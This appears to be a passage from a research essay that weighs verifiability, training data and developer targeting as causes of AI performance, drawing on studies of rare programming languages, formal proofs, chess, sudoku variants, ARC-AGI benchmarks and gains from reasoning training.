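| METR's horizons | Subject area, task length, release date | Cheap scoring in nearly every domain | Data abundance, targeting, tools and errors in human times |
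| ADeLe | Rated demands, question format, model | Text-only questions with automated grading | Overlapping demands and the causes of each ability |

### A verifiability score for occupations

None of these datasets includes a direct rating of how easily someone could check each task. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes close, using language models to rate 17,951 O\*NET tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI on them with reinforcement learning. Tasks that require a body get a zero, and the rest get the average of eight ratings, rescaled to 0–100. One rating covers verification, from code that a computer can test to outcomes on which professionals disagree. Others cover how cheaply a developer could simulate the task and how often the system would get feedback.

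These scores predict what AI could learn, not how well it performs. Comparing them with the MIT acceptance rates shows how easily a regression across occupations could go wrong. The table has the three highest and three lowest job families that Tomei and Klein Teeselink highlight:

| Job family | Training feasibility | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 56.1 | 55.6% |
| Office and administrative support | 53.2 | 63.9% |
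| Business and financial | 50.4 | 55.6% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 11.7 | 69.0% |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 11.0 | 68.0% |
| Construction | 7.6 | 68.4% |

The two columns describe different work, so their correlation of −0.87 doesn't show that making a task easier to train on makes AI worse at it. Construction's low score comes largely from physical tasks, but its acceptance rate covers only written tasks, which might be quite easy to check.

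A fairer comparison would match individual tasks and include only those that both studies kept. It could then use variation within each job family instead of relying on a few group averages. The verification rating should enter the analysis separately, because the overall score combines several explanations. Even one of the score's eight components, feedback density and decomposability, covers two of these explanations.

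Separating the ratings would require care because a single underlying dimension accounts for 69% of their variation, though thousands of matched tasks might make this overlap manageable. The choice of outcome would be harder to fix. If workers miss more faults in hard-to-check answers, they will accept too many of those answers, and the regression will underestimate how much verifiability helps.

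## Programming languages and formal proofs: the same check, less data

Programming languages allow a narrower comparison than occupations do. A researcher can give a model the same problems in Python and in a rarely used language, run the same tests on both sets of answers, and compare the success rates. The tests are about equally fast and reliable in either language, so verifiability stays nearly fixed while the amount of training data differs by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

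Cassano and colleagues established this design in 2022 with MultiPL-E. They translated the exercises and tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises in which a model completes a function and a program tests the result. MultiPL-E now covers 24 languages.

### Two languages newer than the models

Even Racket, one of the rarer languages in MultiPL-E, has about 22,000 public projects on GitHub. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, extended the design to Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages that had their first stable releases in 2024. They drafted the translations with ChatGPT and corrected them by hand. The creator of Gleam checked 50 of the translated exercises and found no major errors.

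The hardest of the three benchmarks, McEval-Hard, has 227 problems, each available in nine languages. Four models attempted every problem ten times: GPT-4o and o3-mini from OpenAI, and two Qwen models with 32 billion weights. All four are now old, which is useful here because their training data included almost no Gleam or MoonBit.

| Language | Public projects on GitHub | Average pass rate | Range across models |
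|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77% | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 71% | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 56% | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 63% | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49% | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 55% | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 36% | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 0.9–1.1% |

Pass rates were 59–89% in the two common languages, 27–84% in the five that researchers call low-resource, and 0–1% in the two with almost no data. The decline is far from steady. Between Python and Racket, the average pass rate falls by about 14 percentage points for each tenfold reduction in public projects. At that rate, Gleam would still have had a pass rate of about 15%, even though only 560 Gleam projects existed before March 2024, around when the training data of at least three of the models ends. A model seems to need some minimum exposure to a language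 before it can use its general programming skill there.

The errors support this reading. About two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, as were 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In most of the other languages, the share was below 10%. The models did better on the easier exercises in HumanEval and MBPP, with pass rates of 5–20%, partly because some answers look the same in many languages. For example, one exercise is to compute the volume of a cube, and a model that has never seen MoonBit can guess that the answer is the side length multiplied by itself twice.

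Project counts are a crude measure of useful data. Lua has about half as many projects as R, but the models did better in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest this is because Lua resembles Python more than R does. If so, some of a model's Python training data is also useful data for Lua.

### Adding the missing data

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried to supply the missing knowledge by adding either five similar examples or relevant documentation to the prompt. They also trained the open models further, using descriptions paired with matching functions for fine-tuning, and whole code files and documentation for further pretraining. The pretraining data contained about 28 million tokens (word fragments) for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit.

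Further pretraining can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, so they applied it to a base version that had not yet learned to follow them. They then restored this ability by arithmetic on the weights:

new model = base model trained on Gleam + (original instruction-following model − original base model)

The pass rates of Qwen 2.5 Coder on McEval-Hard show how much each method helped:

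| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
| Documentation in the prompt | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pretraining of the base version | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pretraining plus the weight arithmetic | 26.1% | 32.6% |

This is better causal evidence than the comparison between languages. The base version solved none of the Gleam problems before the extra pretraining and 12.5% afterwards. The language, problems and tests stayed the same, so more data improved performance without any change in verifiability. After the last step, the model did about as well in MoonBit as in Racket (33%) or Haskell (32%), but far worse than in Python (71%).

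The advantage of pretraining over fine-tuning may come mostly from the amount of data, since the fine-tuning sets contained only 3.6 million tokens of Gleam and half a million of MoonBit. The weight arithmetic doubled the Gleam pass rate without adding any Gleam data. Some of the remaining weakness therefore had a cause other than missing Gleam data, and the model benefited from abilities it had learned elsewhere.

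### Languages designed to be awkward

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used five esoteric languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their values. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions, and a Whitespace program consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like dialogue from a play, and Unlambda programs apply functions to other functions. GitHub lists 684,596 projects under the topic Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

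Five models attempted 80 problems in each language. Sharma and Chopra mention that leading systems score 85–95% on HumanEval and MBPP, but the same 80 problems allow a closer comparison. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, scores ranged from 0% to 11.2%, and no model solved a problem above the easiest of four levels.

Each prompt included documentation for the language. Adding three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. The best result, 11.2%, came from GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, in a test where an interpreter (a program that runs code) showed the model its actual and expected outputs and the model could revise its answer up to five times. Even an exact check during the work helped little in this form.

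Differences among the five languages are weak evidence that data is the main cause. The rank correlation between a language's project count and its best score is only 0.1, though five languages are too few to establish much. Sharma and Chopra report that models mostly wrote faulty programs in the better-represented languages and programs that would not run in the scarcer ones. But they put Befunge-98, with 86 projects, in the first group and Whitespace, with 125, in the second. The pattern may therefore depend more on the languages' grammar than on the amount of data.

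### Python programs that write Brainfuck

A June 2026 follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), gave models much more freedom. It tested six coding agents that could edit files, run other programs and use the interpreter without limit. The agents worked through the 80 problems in order, keeping their files as they went. They could submit three answers per problem, and the only feedback on each was how many of six hidden tests it passed. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

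| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning setting. Its best score in Brainfuck rose from 6% to 99%, and its score in Whitespace from zero to 100%. New training data is an unlikely explanation, since the model was the same. But the studies differed in several ways, including the number of interpreter runs and whether the model could reuse code from earlier problems.

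In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar language instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. Opus 4.6 started using it in Brainfuck on a problem that asks for the sum of two integers. Its first answer, written directly in Brainfuck, was 1,884 characters long and failed. It then wrote Python functions for small operations, such as copying a memory cell, and combined them into a generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. Opus reused the functions on later problems, and when a program failed, it corrected the Python and regenerated the Brainfuck.

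A run-time check and a language with plenty of training data can therefore compensate for missing data. By running its Brainfuck code in an interpreter, the agent can find mistakes that training did not teach it to avoid. It can then keep each correction in a named function in Python, which it already writes well. The agent has to get each Brainfuck operation right only once, rather than every time the operation occurs, as it would if it wrote the code by hand.

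Sharma and colleagues tested this explanation by forbidding generators, which they enforced by taking away the agents' command line. In Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Some of the drop may come from losing other uses of the command line. When the agents could write generators only in JavaScript, Opus solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. When they could use only Rust, Opus solved 55 and GPT-5.4 solved 79, so the technique doesn't depend on Python.

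Weaker agents needed more than advice to use generators. Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems with written advice, but solved 64 with a small library of working Python functions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku 4.5 reached only 7 even with the library. Haiku also stayed near the bottom however many interpreter runs it was allowed, whereas Opus improved as the limit rose, so feedback apparently helps only agents that can turn it into working code.

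The Python generators also make the problems easier to break up, because Python lets an agent build a solution in parts and test each one, while Brainfuck has no named functions or variables. JavaScript and Rust offer the same advantage, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the language being familiar and how much from the work being easier to divide. Testing an unfamiliar language that has named functions and variables would help separate the two.

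### What else differs between the languages

The esoteric languages are intrinsically harder, for people as well as for models, and Sharma and Chopra have no human scores for comparison. They argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low results, because AI has solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries. But a system can be good at finding proofs and still lose track of its position in 24,500 characters of Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra accept that a full causal claim would require an artificial language of matched complexity and control over how much of it is in each model's training data.

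Tokenisation, the way a model divides text into fragments, is another possible cause, because a tokeniser built for ordinary text might handle runs of spaces and tabs badly. Sharma and Chopra checked this for Whitespace and found that current tokenisers have separate tokens for the characters it needs and reproduced a correct program exactly. This rules out a simple technical barrier, but a long run of invisible characters could still be hard for a model to compose. In the agent study, Opus wrote an 84-line Python program to produce Whitespace code before submitting its first answer, and went on to solve all 80 problems. The earlier score of zero may therefore largely reflect the difficulty of producing the characters directly.

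A third difference is that these languages are commercially neglected. Sharma and Chopra count this as an advantage, since companies have no reason to train on the languages and the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. But it also means that low data and low developer targeting occur together, a problem that recurs in tests on neglected puzzles and games. Gleam and MoonBit have the same problem, because developers could hardly have targeted languages that did not yet have a stable release.

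Developers' neglect of some languages also undermines the claim that verifiability is the same across languages. All these languages allow automatic checks, but developers probably use them to reward models far more often in Python than in Brainfuck. A model that does better in Python may have benefited from more text, more rewarded practice or both. Python also has an advantage on standard exercises because many people have published solutions in it.

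Gleam and Haskell make a fairer comparison than Python and Brainfuck, since both are functional languages with strict types and neither was designed to be difficult. Haskell's pass rates on McEval-Hard were 27–84%, so a large gap remains even when neither language has an esoteric grammar. MoonBit could be paired with Rust, which has similar function syntax and about a million public projects. Researchers could also compare features added to one language before and after a model's training, if they matched the tasks for difficulty. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of data as well as training one model further on one language, as Giagnorio and colleagues did.

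### Formal proof

Formal proofs, written in languages such as Lean, have an even better check but little training data. Far more proofs are available in ordinary mathematical prose, but a person or another model has to judge them.

Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, don't show a lasting advantage for formal checking. As Sharma and Chopra recount, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of six problems in 2024 and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof works in Lean and was trained through reinforcement learning. A later Google system, Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. Its result shows that a model can reach the top level at this contest without a formal checker for its answers, but the comparison can't show which kind of proof suits AI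 better, because Gemini Deep Think was also more advanced and faced different problems.

Lean may also not be a good example of scarce data. Its main library, Mathlib, contains hundreds of thousands of proved statements, while the standard library of Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, contains only hundreds. A programmer using Verus writes a specification, which states what a function must do, and adds proof steps until the tool can confirm that the code meets the specification.

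Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, collected 849 such proof tasks from eight real software systems, including operating and storage systems. They removed the human proofs and asked models to write new ones. With an ordinary coding agent that could run Verus, success rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Memorised answers can't explain the high scores. One of the systems, Atmosphere, was not public when developers trained the models, yet Sonnet 4.5 proved 83% of Atmosphere's tasks and Opus 4.5 proved 93%, almost the same as their rates on the whole benchmark (81% and 94%). The lines Sonnet added also had a median overlap of only 6.5% with the human ones. But Atmosphere doesn't control for exposure to Verus itself, since other Verus projects were already public.

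The results depended heavily on the models checking their proofs as they worked. Sonnet 4.5's first attempt was correct on only 3% of tasks, and it usually had to run Verus, read the errors and revise. The models also had some help with the limited training data, because each task included all the definitions it needed, the agent had a copy of the standard library, and Verus proofs use Rust syntax, which is common in training data. Even so, o4-mini often made syntax errors and used statements that did not exist, much as the older models did in Gleam.

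Yang and colleagues also varied how well the tasks were divided. In 460 tasks, the human proof relied on lemmas, which are smaller statements that a programmer proves first. The normal version of each task listed these lemmas without their proofs, and a harder version left them out. Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the normal versions and 87% of the harder ones, while Sonnet 4.5 fell from 71% to 57%. In the most difficult system, Opus proved 83% of the normal tasks but 41% of those without lemmas, and each attempt without lemmas cost an average of $96. Both versions used the same checker and the same trained models, so decomposition can matter a great deal even when verification is perfect. However, some of the drop reflects extra work, because a model without the lemmas may have to prove them as well.

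VeruSAGE-Bench has no data-rich version of the same tasks, so it can't measure how much the scarcity of Verus proofs lowers the scores. Its results do show that abundant examples aren't always essential, because a strong model can do well with few examples of exactly the right kind when it can run a reliable check, knows a closely related language and has the relevant definitions.

### The combination nobody tested

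All these studies vary the data, or the help that makes up for missing data, while an automatic check remains available. They therefore provide more evidence about how data affects performance when a check is available than about how a check affects performance for a given amount of data. A model working alone needs some exposure to a language almost without exception, and further pretraining on the language raises performance. For a capable agent with an interpreter, the same lack of data can matter very little.

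A researcher could estimate what training-time checks contribute by training two copies of the Qwen model that had been further pretrained on Gleam. One copy would practise on Gleam problems and receive a reward whenever its code passed the tests. The other would get the same problems and the same number of attempts, but no test-based reward. Giagnorio and colleagues did not train with test-based rewards, so the 45-point gap between Gleam and Python that remained at the end of their study could reflect a lack of data, a lack of practice or differences between the languages.

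The same experiment on the original model might fail for lack of data. If the model had a 0.4% chance of solving each Gleam problem, 64 attempts per problem would produce at least one success on only about 23% of problems. In practice its successes would cluster on a few easy problems, so training would have even fewer problems with a success to reward. At the 26% success rate it reached after the extra data, 64 attempts would almost always include a success if every problem had the same chance of being solved. Data and checks may therefore partly complement each other. If so, no single number would describe the effect of checks, which would be near zero in a language the model barely knows but could be large in one it knows moderately well.

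## Puzzles and games that developers did not set out to master

Studies of rare languages vary the data while keeping an exact check. Puzzles and games help test whether such a check is enough by itself for good performance. A program can mark a finished sudoku or referee a chess game almost instantly, but few customers pay for an AI system that plays chess. If verifiability alone determined performance, models would do well on every task that a program can check quickly and exactly, regardless of demand. If they do badly on such tasks until companies take an interest, verifiability can't be the whole explanation.

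Poor results on a neglected puzzle would not refute verifier's law, because they can only show how models perform when a check exists but developers, as far as outsiders know, have made little use of it. To refute the law, someone would have to train a model intensively with a good check and still fail.

### Chess

Chess meets all five of Wei's conditions. The rules determine who has won, and a chess engine, a program much stronger than any human player, can quickly rate thousands of positions on a fine scale. Public records include many millions of human games.

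Researchers showed long ago that training with this check works. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, recalls that computers had been better than humans at chess for at least 25 years. Designers gave the neural networks that played well the rules and the goal, then trained them by reinforcement learning through self-play. Carlini wrote this because OpenAI had just released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that played good chess without being built for it.

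*Debunking the Chessboard* put this model at around 1750 Elo, the level of a good club player, although it tried an illegal move in 16% of games. Elo is a rating scale on which a player who is d points stronger than an opponent can expect this share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of about 91%. The chat version of GPT-3.5 was much less reliable at chess, and so was GPT-4, which was better at almost everything else. The study concluded that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess.

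A later explanation emphasized how the models were prompted. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues whatever text it receives, so it can extend the record of a game, while a chat model receives the same game as a message in a conversation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, reports that the blogger Dynomight found that the chat format greatly reduces the quality of the moves. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4o played almost as well as the older model. A model can thus score low on a neglected game even when it already has the skill to play it better. Companies find and fix such problems quickly in coding, where customers complain, but have little reason to look for them in chess.

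OpenAI has also confirmed part of the rumour about chess data that Karpathy repeated. Its superalignment team wrote in 2023 that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, filtered to players rated at least 1800. The filter suggests that someone paid deliberate attention to chess. But the team did not say that the games caused GPT-4's improvement, and its statement does not cover GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. In any case, learning to predict good players' moves is imitation, which does not use the check.

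Reasoning models, which developers train heavily on checkable problems in mathematics and code, did not become strong chess players as a result. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models in a conversation where they chose their own actions, and OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, reached only 758 Elo. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that no model they tested could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at human amateur level, and that some models lost to an opponent that moved at random. The 758 Elo is not comparable with the earlier 1750, because the opponents and formats differed. Both studies predate the models of 2026, which may play much better.

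The ChessArena team also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess. The fine-tuned model performed nearly as well as reasoning models many times its size, so a modest amount of deliberate training made up for a large difference in general ability. This supports developer targeting as a cause of better performance, although the same training may also have given the model more chess data.

Chess is still an imperfect test of targeting. A model playing without an engine has no run-time check on whether a move was good, and it can't take the move back. Someone who thinks AI's strength in coding comes from running tests and correcting mistakes would also expect it to play chess badly, however much developers cared about the game.

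### Sudoku variants and video games

*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 puzzles, 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 grids and 70 on 9×9 grids. Twenty are difficult ordinary sudokus, and most of the others add unusual rules. For example, the digits along an arrow may have to add up to the digit in the circle at its base. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so a program can mark an answer by comparing it with the solution.

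Seely and colleagues described every puzzle in text because most models, including o3, had trouble turning a picture of a 9×9 grid into accurate coordinates. Given a picture, a model might have failed because it misread the grid. They also gave the models no tools. A model that could run code could easily solve an ordinary sudoku with a short search program.

The best model in May 2025, o3-mini on its high setting, solved 11 of the 15 smallest puzzles, 1 of the 15 medium ones and 2 of the 70 largest. The check works equally well at every size, so it can't explain the drop from 73% to 3%. As of March 2026, GPT-5 High had the leading score on the 9×9 puzzles, 18 out of 70 (25.7%), according to The Aggregate Digest. That model dates from August 2025, so its score is weak evidence about current systems.

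Length does not fully explain the failures either. An expert took about 35 minutes to solve "Ascension", a 9×9 puzzle rated as easy, and none of the models made any progress on it. METR estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had time horizons of 50 minutes or more in contest mathematics and software. This comparison rests on one puzzle and one expert, but it suggests that sudoku variants were unusually hard for AI relative to the time they take people.

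Training material exists. One website hosts more than 27,000 variants, and the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic has published over 3,000 videos in which the hosts explain each deduction aloud. Seely and colleagues released transcripts of these videos with the benchmark. Sakana AI, the company behind the project, points out that developers could apply imitation and reinforcement learning directly. A developer who wanted a model to master these puzzles would have worked examples and a way to check answers, though this might still not be enough for the hardest puzzles, which can take experts hours.

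Results on other games are mixed. The top score the Aggregate Digest lists for EnigmaEval, a set of difficult puzzles with short, checkable answers, is only 23.82%, by GPT-5.4 Pro. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed from screen images. The same model beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. It can't have learned that game from its training data, so some of its skill must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the first Slay the Spire. People chose to publicise these successes, which don't show how often the model fails.

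### A check that waited five years

AI companies neglected the ARC-AGI puzzles at first but later began advertising their results on them. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the puzzles in 2019 to test reasoning that doesn't depend on specialised knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell is correct.

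This exact check was available from the start, yet language models made little progress for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% with a brute-force search through hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. Leading systems scored about 3.0% on it in May 2025. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second in July 2026.

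Verifiability did not change over this period, so it can't explain when the scores rose, though it may have been necessary for the rise. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) attribute the rise to reasoning models. They argue that such models can reliably automate a domain if pretraining covered it well enough and an exact check provides feedback. Both conditions cost money to meet, so investment determines which domains improve first. On this view, verifiability, data and targeting are parts of one mechanism.

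The foundation that runs the benchmark, ARC Prize, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how a developer could train for such puzzles:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program throws out the wrong answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeats the process.

If a model has practised on millions of puzzles, few hidden test puzzles would be very different from all of them. Keeping the test secret prevents the model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of preparation.

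Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this has happened, "accidentally or intentionally", but say that they can't measure how much it helped. Their evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mention neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet Gemini called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI's own displays use for those numbers.

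This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence that Google targeted the test, because people have discussed the puzzles online for years and Gemini could have learned the colours in ordinary pretraining. It also doesn't show that Google rewarded the model for right answers. Developers had a motive to train for the test by then, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models in 2025.

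Specialised training can achieve a lot on these puzzles without a large general model. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million weights that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, though only 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Specialised training alone could plausibly account for much of the progress on ARC-AGI-1.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, to make such preparation harder. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Twenty-five games are public, and another 110 are hidden and deliberately different from the public ones. People with no practice can solve all of them. These are some of the scores on one hidden set of 55 games, using ARC Prize's official harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back:

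| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

Part of the steepness comes from the scoring rule, under which a moderate improvement in play can multiply the score. The score for each completed level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the model needs, squared. A model that needs as many actions as a person gets 100%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of five levels gets at most 6.7% for the game.

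The harness also matters a great deal, and its effect is the easiest to isolate because a researcher can change it while keeping the model the same. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game became too long. When OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

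Some of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in the table may have the same cause. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. Chollet responded that general settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness built with knowledge of the benchmark is not.

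In later tests by ARC Prize, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that keeps its reasoning and summarises long conversations. It scored 96.7% on the second harness even with its reasoning turned off. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses as well as different models.

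It isn't possible to say exactly how much of that 92-point difference is due to the harness, even in principle, because the answer depends on which change comes first. Suppose the better harness would have multiplied Sol's score on the hidden games by the same factor as on the public ones, from 7.8% to about 22.5%. The difference then splits in two ways:

| Order of the changes | Due to the harness | Due to the model |
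|---|---|---|
| Harness, then model | 15 points | 77 points |
| Model, then harness | 37 points | 55 points |

The harness accounts for between 16% and 40% of the difference. The two orders give different figures because Astra gains more from a good memory than Sol does.

The official harness let a model carry its visible notes from one turn to the next in both March and September, so a change of harness probably explains little of the rise from 0.50% to 62.7%. Some mixture of targeting and general progress explains the rest. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote unusually compact notes, using a sort of improvised algebra to record the positions of objects and the order of moves. Extensive programming practice might well lead a model to do this in an unfamiliar game, but so might practice on thousands of similar games.

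### How to detect targeting

AI companies seldom disclose which tasks they train on, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs, such as uneven improvement. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after seeing only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The gains depended on whether the researchers' strategies happened to fit the game.

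Narrow training on the public games would probably produce a similar pattern in a model's scores. Such training is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Astra scored nearly perfectly on hidden games. But a company could also train a model on a wide variety of generated games in the ARC-AGI-3 format, which might raise its scores on all the hidden games fairly evenly.

Publication dates offer another approach. A researcher could create two sets of puzzles that people and current models find equally hard, publish one and keep the other secret. After a year, the researcher would test new models on both sets using the same harness and compare the improvements:

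effect of publication = (published after − published before) − (secret after − secret before)

Suppose scores rise from 1% to 60% on the published set and from 1% to 45% on the secret one. Publication then accounts for 15 points of the 59-point rise, and the other 44 come from whatever raised both scores. This method, called difference-in-differences, would underestimate targeting if practice on the published puzzles also helped with the secret ones, which is more likely the more alike the sets are. The method also requires the secret set to stay secret. ARC Prize sends the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games to companies' models over the internet when it tests them, and acknowledges that this carries a small risk of leaks.

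It would be quicker to run Sol and Astra on existing puzzles that no company advertises results on, such as sudoku variants. If Astra were far ahead on ARC-AGI-3 but hardly ahead on the others, targeting would seem the better explanation. The comparison would have to allow for differences between the tasks. Chess requires keeping track of a position, sudoku variants require long deductions, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards exploration, so a model could improve at one and not the others for reasons unrelated to training effort. Chess also has far more recorded human play than the other two.

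Researchers could also measure how much targeting can improve performance by training an open model on increasing numbers of generated puzzles and testing it on hidden ones, as the ChessArena team did on a small scale with fine-tuning. If a few thousand puzzles produced most of the improvement seen in commercial models, targeting would be a plausible explanation, though this would not prove that the companies had done it.

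In a regression across tasks, ARC-AGI-1 would have the same verifiability score in 2020 as in 2026, because anyone could check an answer equally well in both years. But developers probably changed how much they trained with that check or a similar one, so the regression needs a separate variable for this training, with a date for each model. For most puzzles, only the developers could supply that data.

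## Gains by domain before and after reasoning training

Outsiders rarely know when a developer began training with automatic checks, but the arrival of reasoning models gives a rough date. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train such models largely through RLVR, and they began with mathematics, programming contests and logic, where a program can grade the answers. If training-time checks raise performance, scores since then should have risen more in these domains than in writing, law or factual recall.

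### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences, the method suggested earlier for published and secret puzzles, suits this situation. The treated group is the domains that received RLVR, and the control group is the domains that did not:

D = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

T and C are the average scores of the treated and control domains, before RLVR (0) and after it (1).

The subtraction removes two confounds that spoil a comparison at a single date. A lasting advantage of mathematics, such as plentiful training text, raises T₀ and T₁ equally and cancels out. So does anything that lifts all domains by the same amount, as larger models might. What remains is the effect of RLVR, under three assumptions:

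- Parallel trends: without RLVR, both groups would have improved by the same amount.
- No spillover: practice in the treated domains does not change scores in the control domains.
- Known treatment: the researcher knows when RLVR began and which domains received it.

Even then, D is the effect on the domains that companies chose for RLVR, presumably because they expected it to work there. The same training might do less for law.

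### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an earlier model without reasoning training. AIME is a math contest for American high-school students, MATH is a set of math competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 |
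| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 |

Scores on MATH and the biology questions started at almost the same level, so their gains can be compared fairly. With MATH as the treated group and biology as the control, D is 26.9 points. But every test in the table has an answer key, and although a developer could check a biology answer as easily as a physics answer, the physics score rose four times as much as the biology score. Perhaps o1's training included more problems like the physics questions, or perhaps physics questions need more calculation, which benefits from written steps.

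OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. This fits the verifiability explanation, although GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many undisclosed ways. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows how much such differences can matter. It measured "warm restraint", a quality of conversational behaviour, and found large drops when it compared reasoning models with separately trained chat models, but no significant drop in any of the 11 models in which it switched reasoning on and off.

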